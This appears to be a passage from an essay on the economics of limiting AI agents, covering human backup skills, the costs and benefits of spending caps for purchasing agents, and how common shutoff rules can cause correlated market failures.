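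The study gives a firm that relies on human backup good reason to check whether its staff can still do the work without AI. The firm could have them work without it one day a month and compare their results with those from before the firm adopted AI. This would reduce output somewhat, but it would also keep staff in practice. New employees who have only worked with AI will need more than a day a month, because they still have to learn the skills.

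### Who pays for the limits

Limits cost money even when nothing goes wrong. A spending cap blocks good purchases as well as bad ones, and a staged release delays the benefits for most customers. A firm that uses such limits may lose business to one that doesn't.

Suppose the $1,000 cap costs each agent's owner $1 a day in missed bargains, or $365 million a year for the million agents, and that without caps, a shared flaw would cost $10 billion once every 20 years, an average of $500 million a year. If the caps prevented most of that loss, the owners as a group would benefit from keeping them. But an owner who removes the cap from one agent saves $365 a year and increases the total risk by only about a millionth. If customers or other firms would bear some of the damage, the owner has even more reason to remove the cap.

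Supporters of limits reply that common rules remove this disadvantage. A stock market's circuit breaker doesn't penalise careful brokers, because everyone has to stop at once. If every purchasing agent had a cap, no firm could win customers by dropping its own. This answers the complaint about competition, though firms abroad might not be subject to the rule. Agents would still miss bargains, so regulators would have to show that the protection is worth more than those bargains.

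Common rules can also create a common-cause failure. If a regulator makes every trading firm switch off its agents after a 5% loss, a bad morning could push them all past 5% together, and thousands of buyers would leave the market at the same moment. The regulator could reduce this risk by making 5% the maximum and letting firms choose different lower thresholds, though the most cautious firms would then again stop before their rivals.
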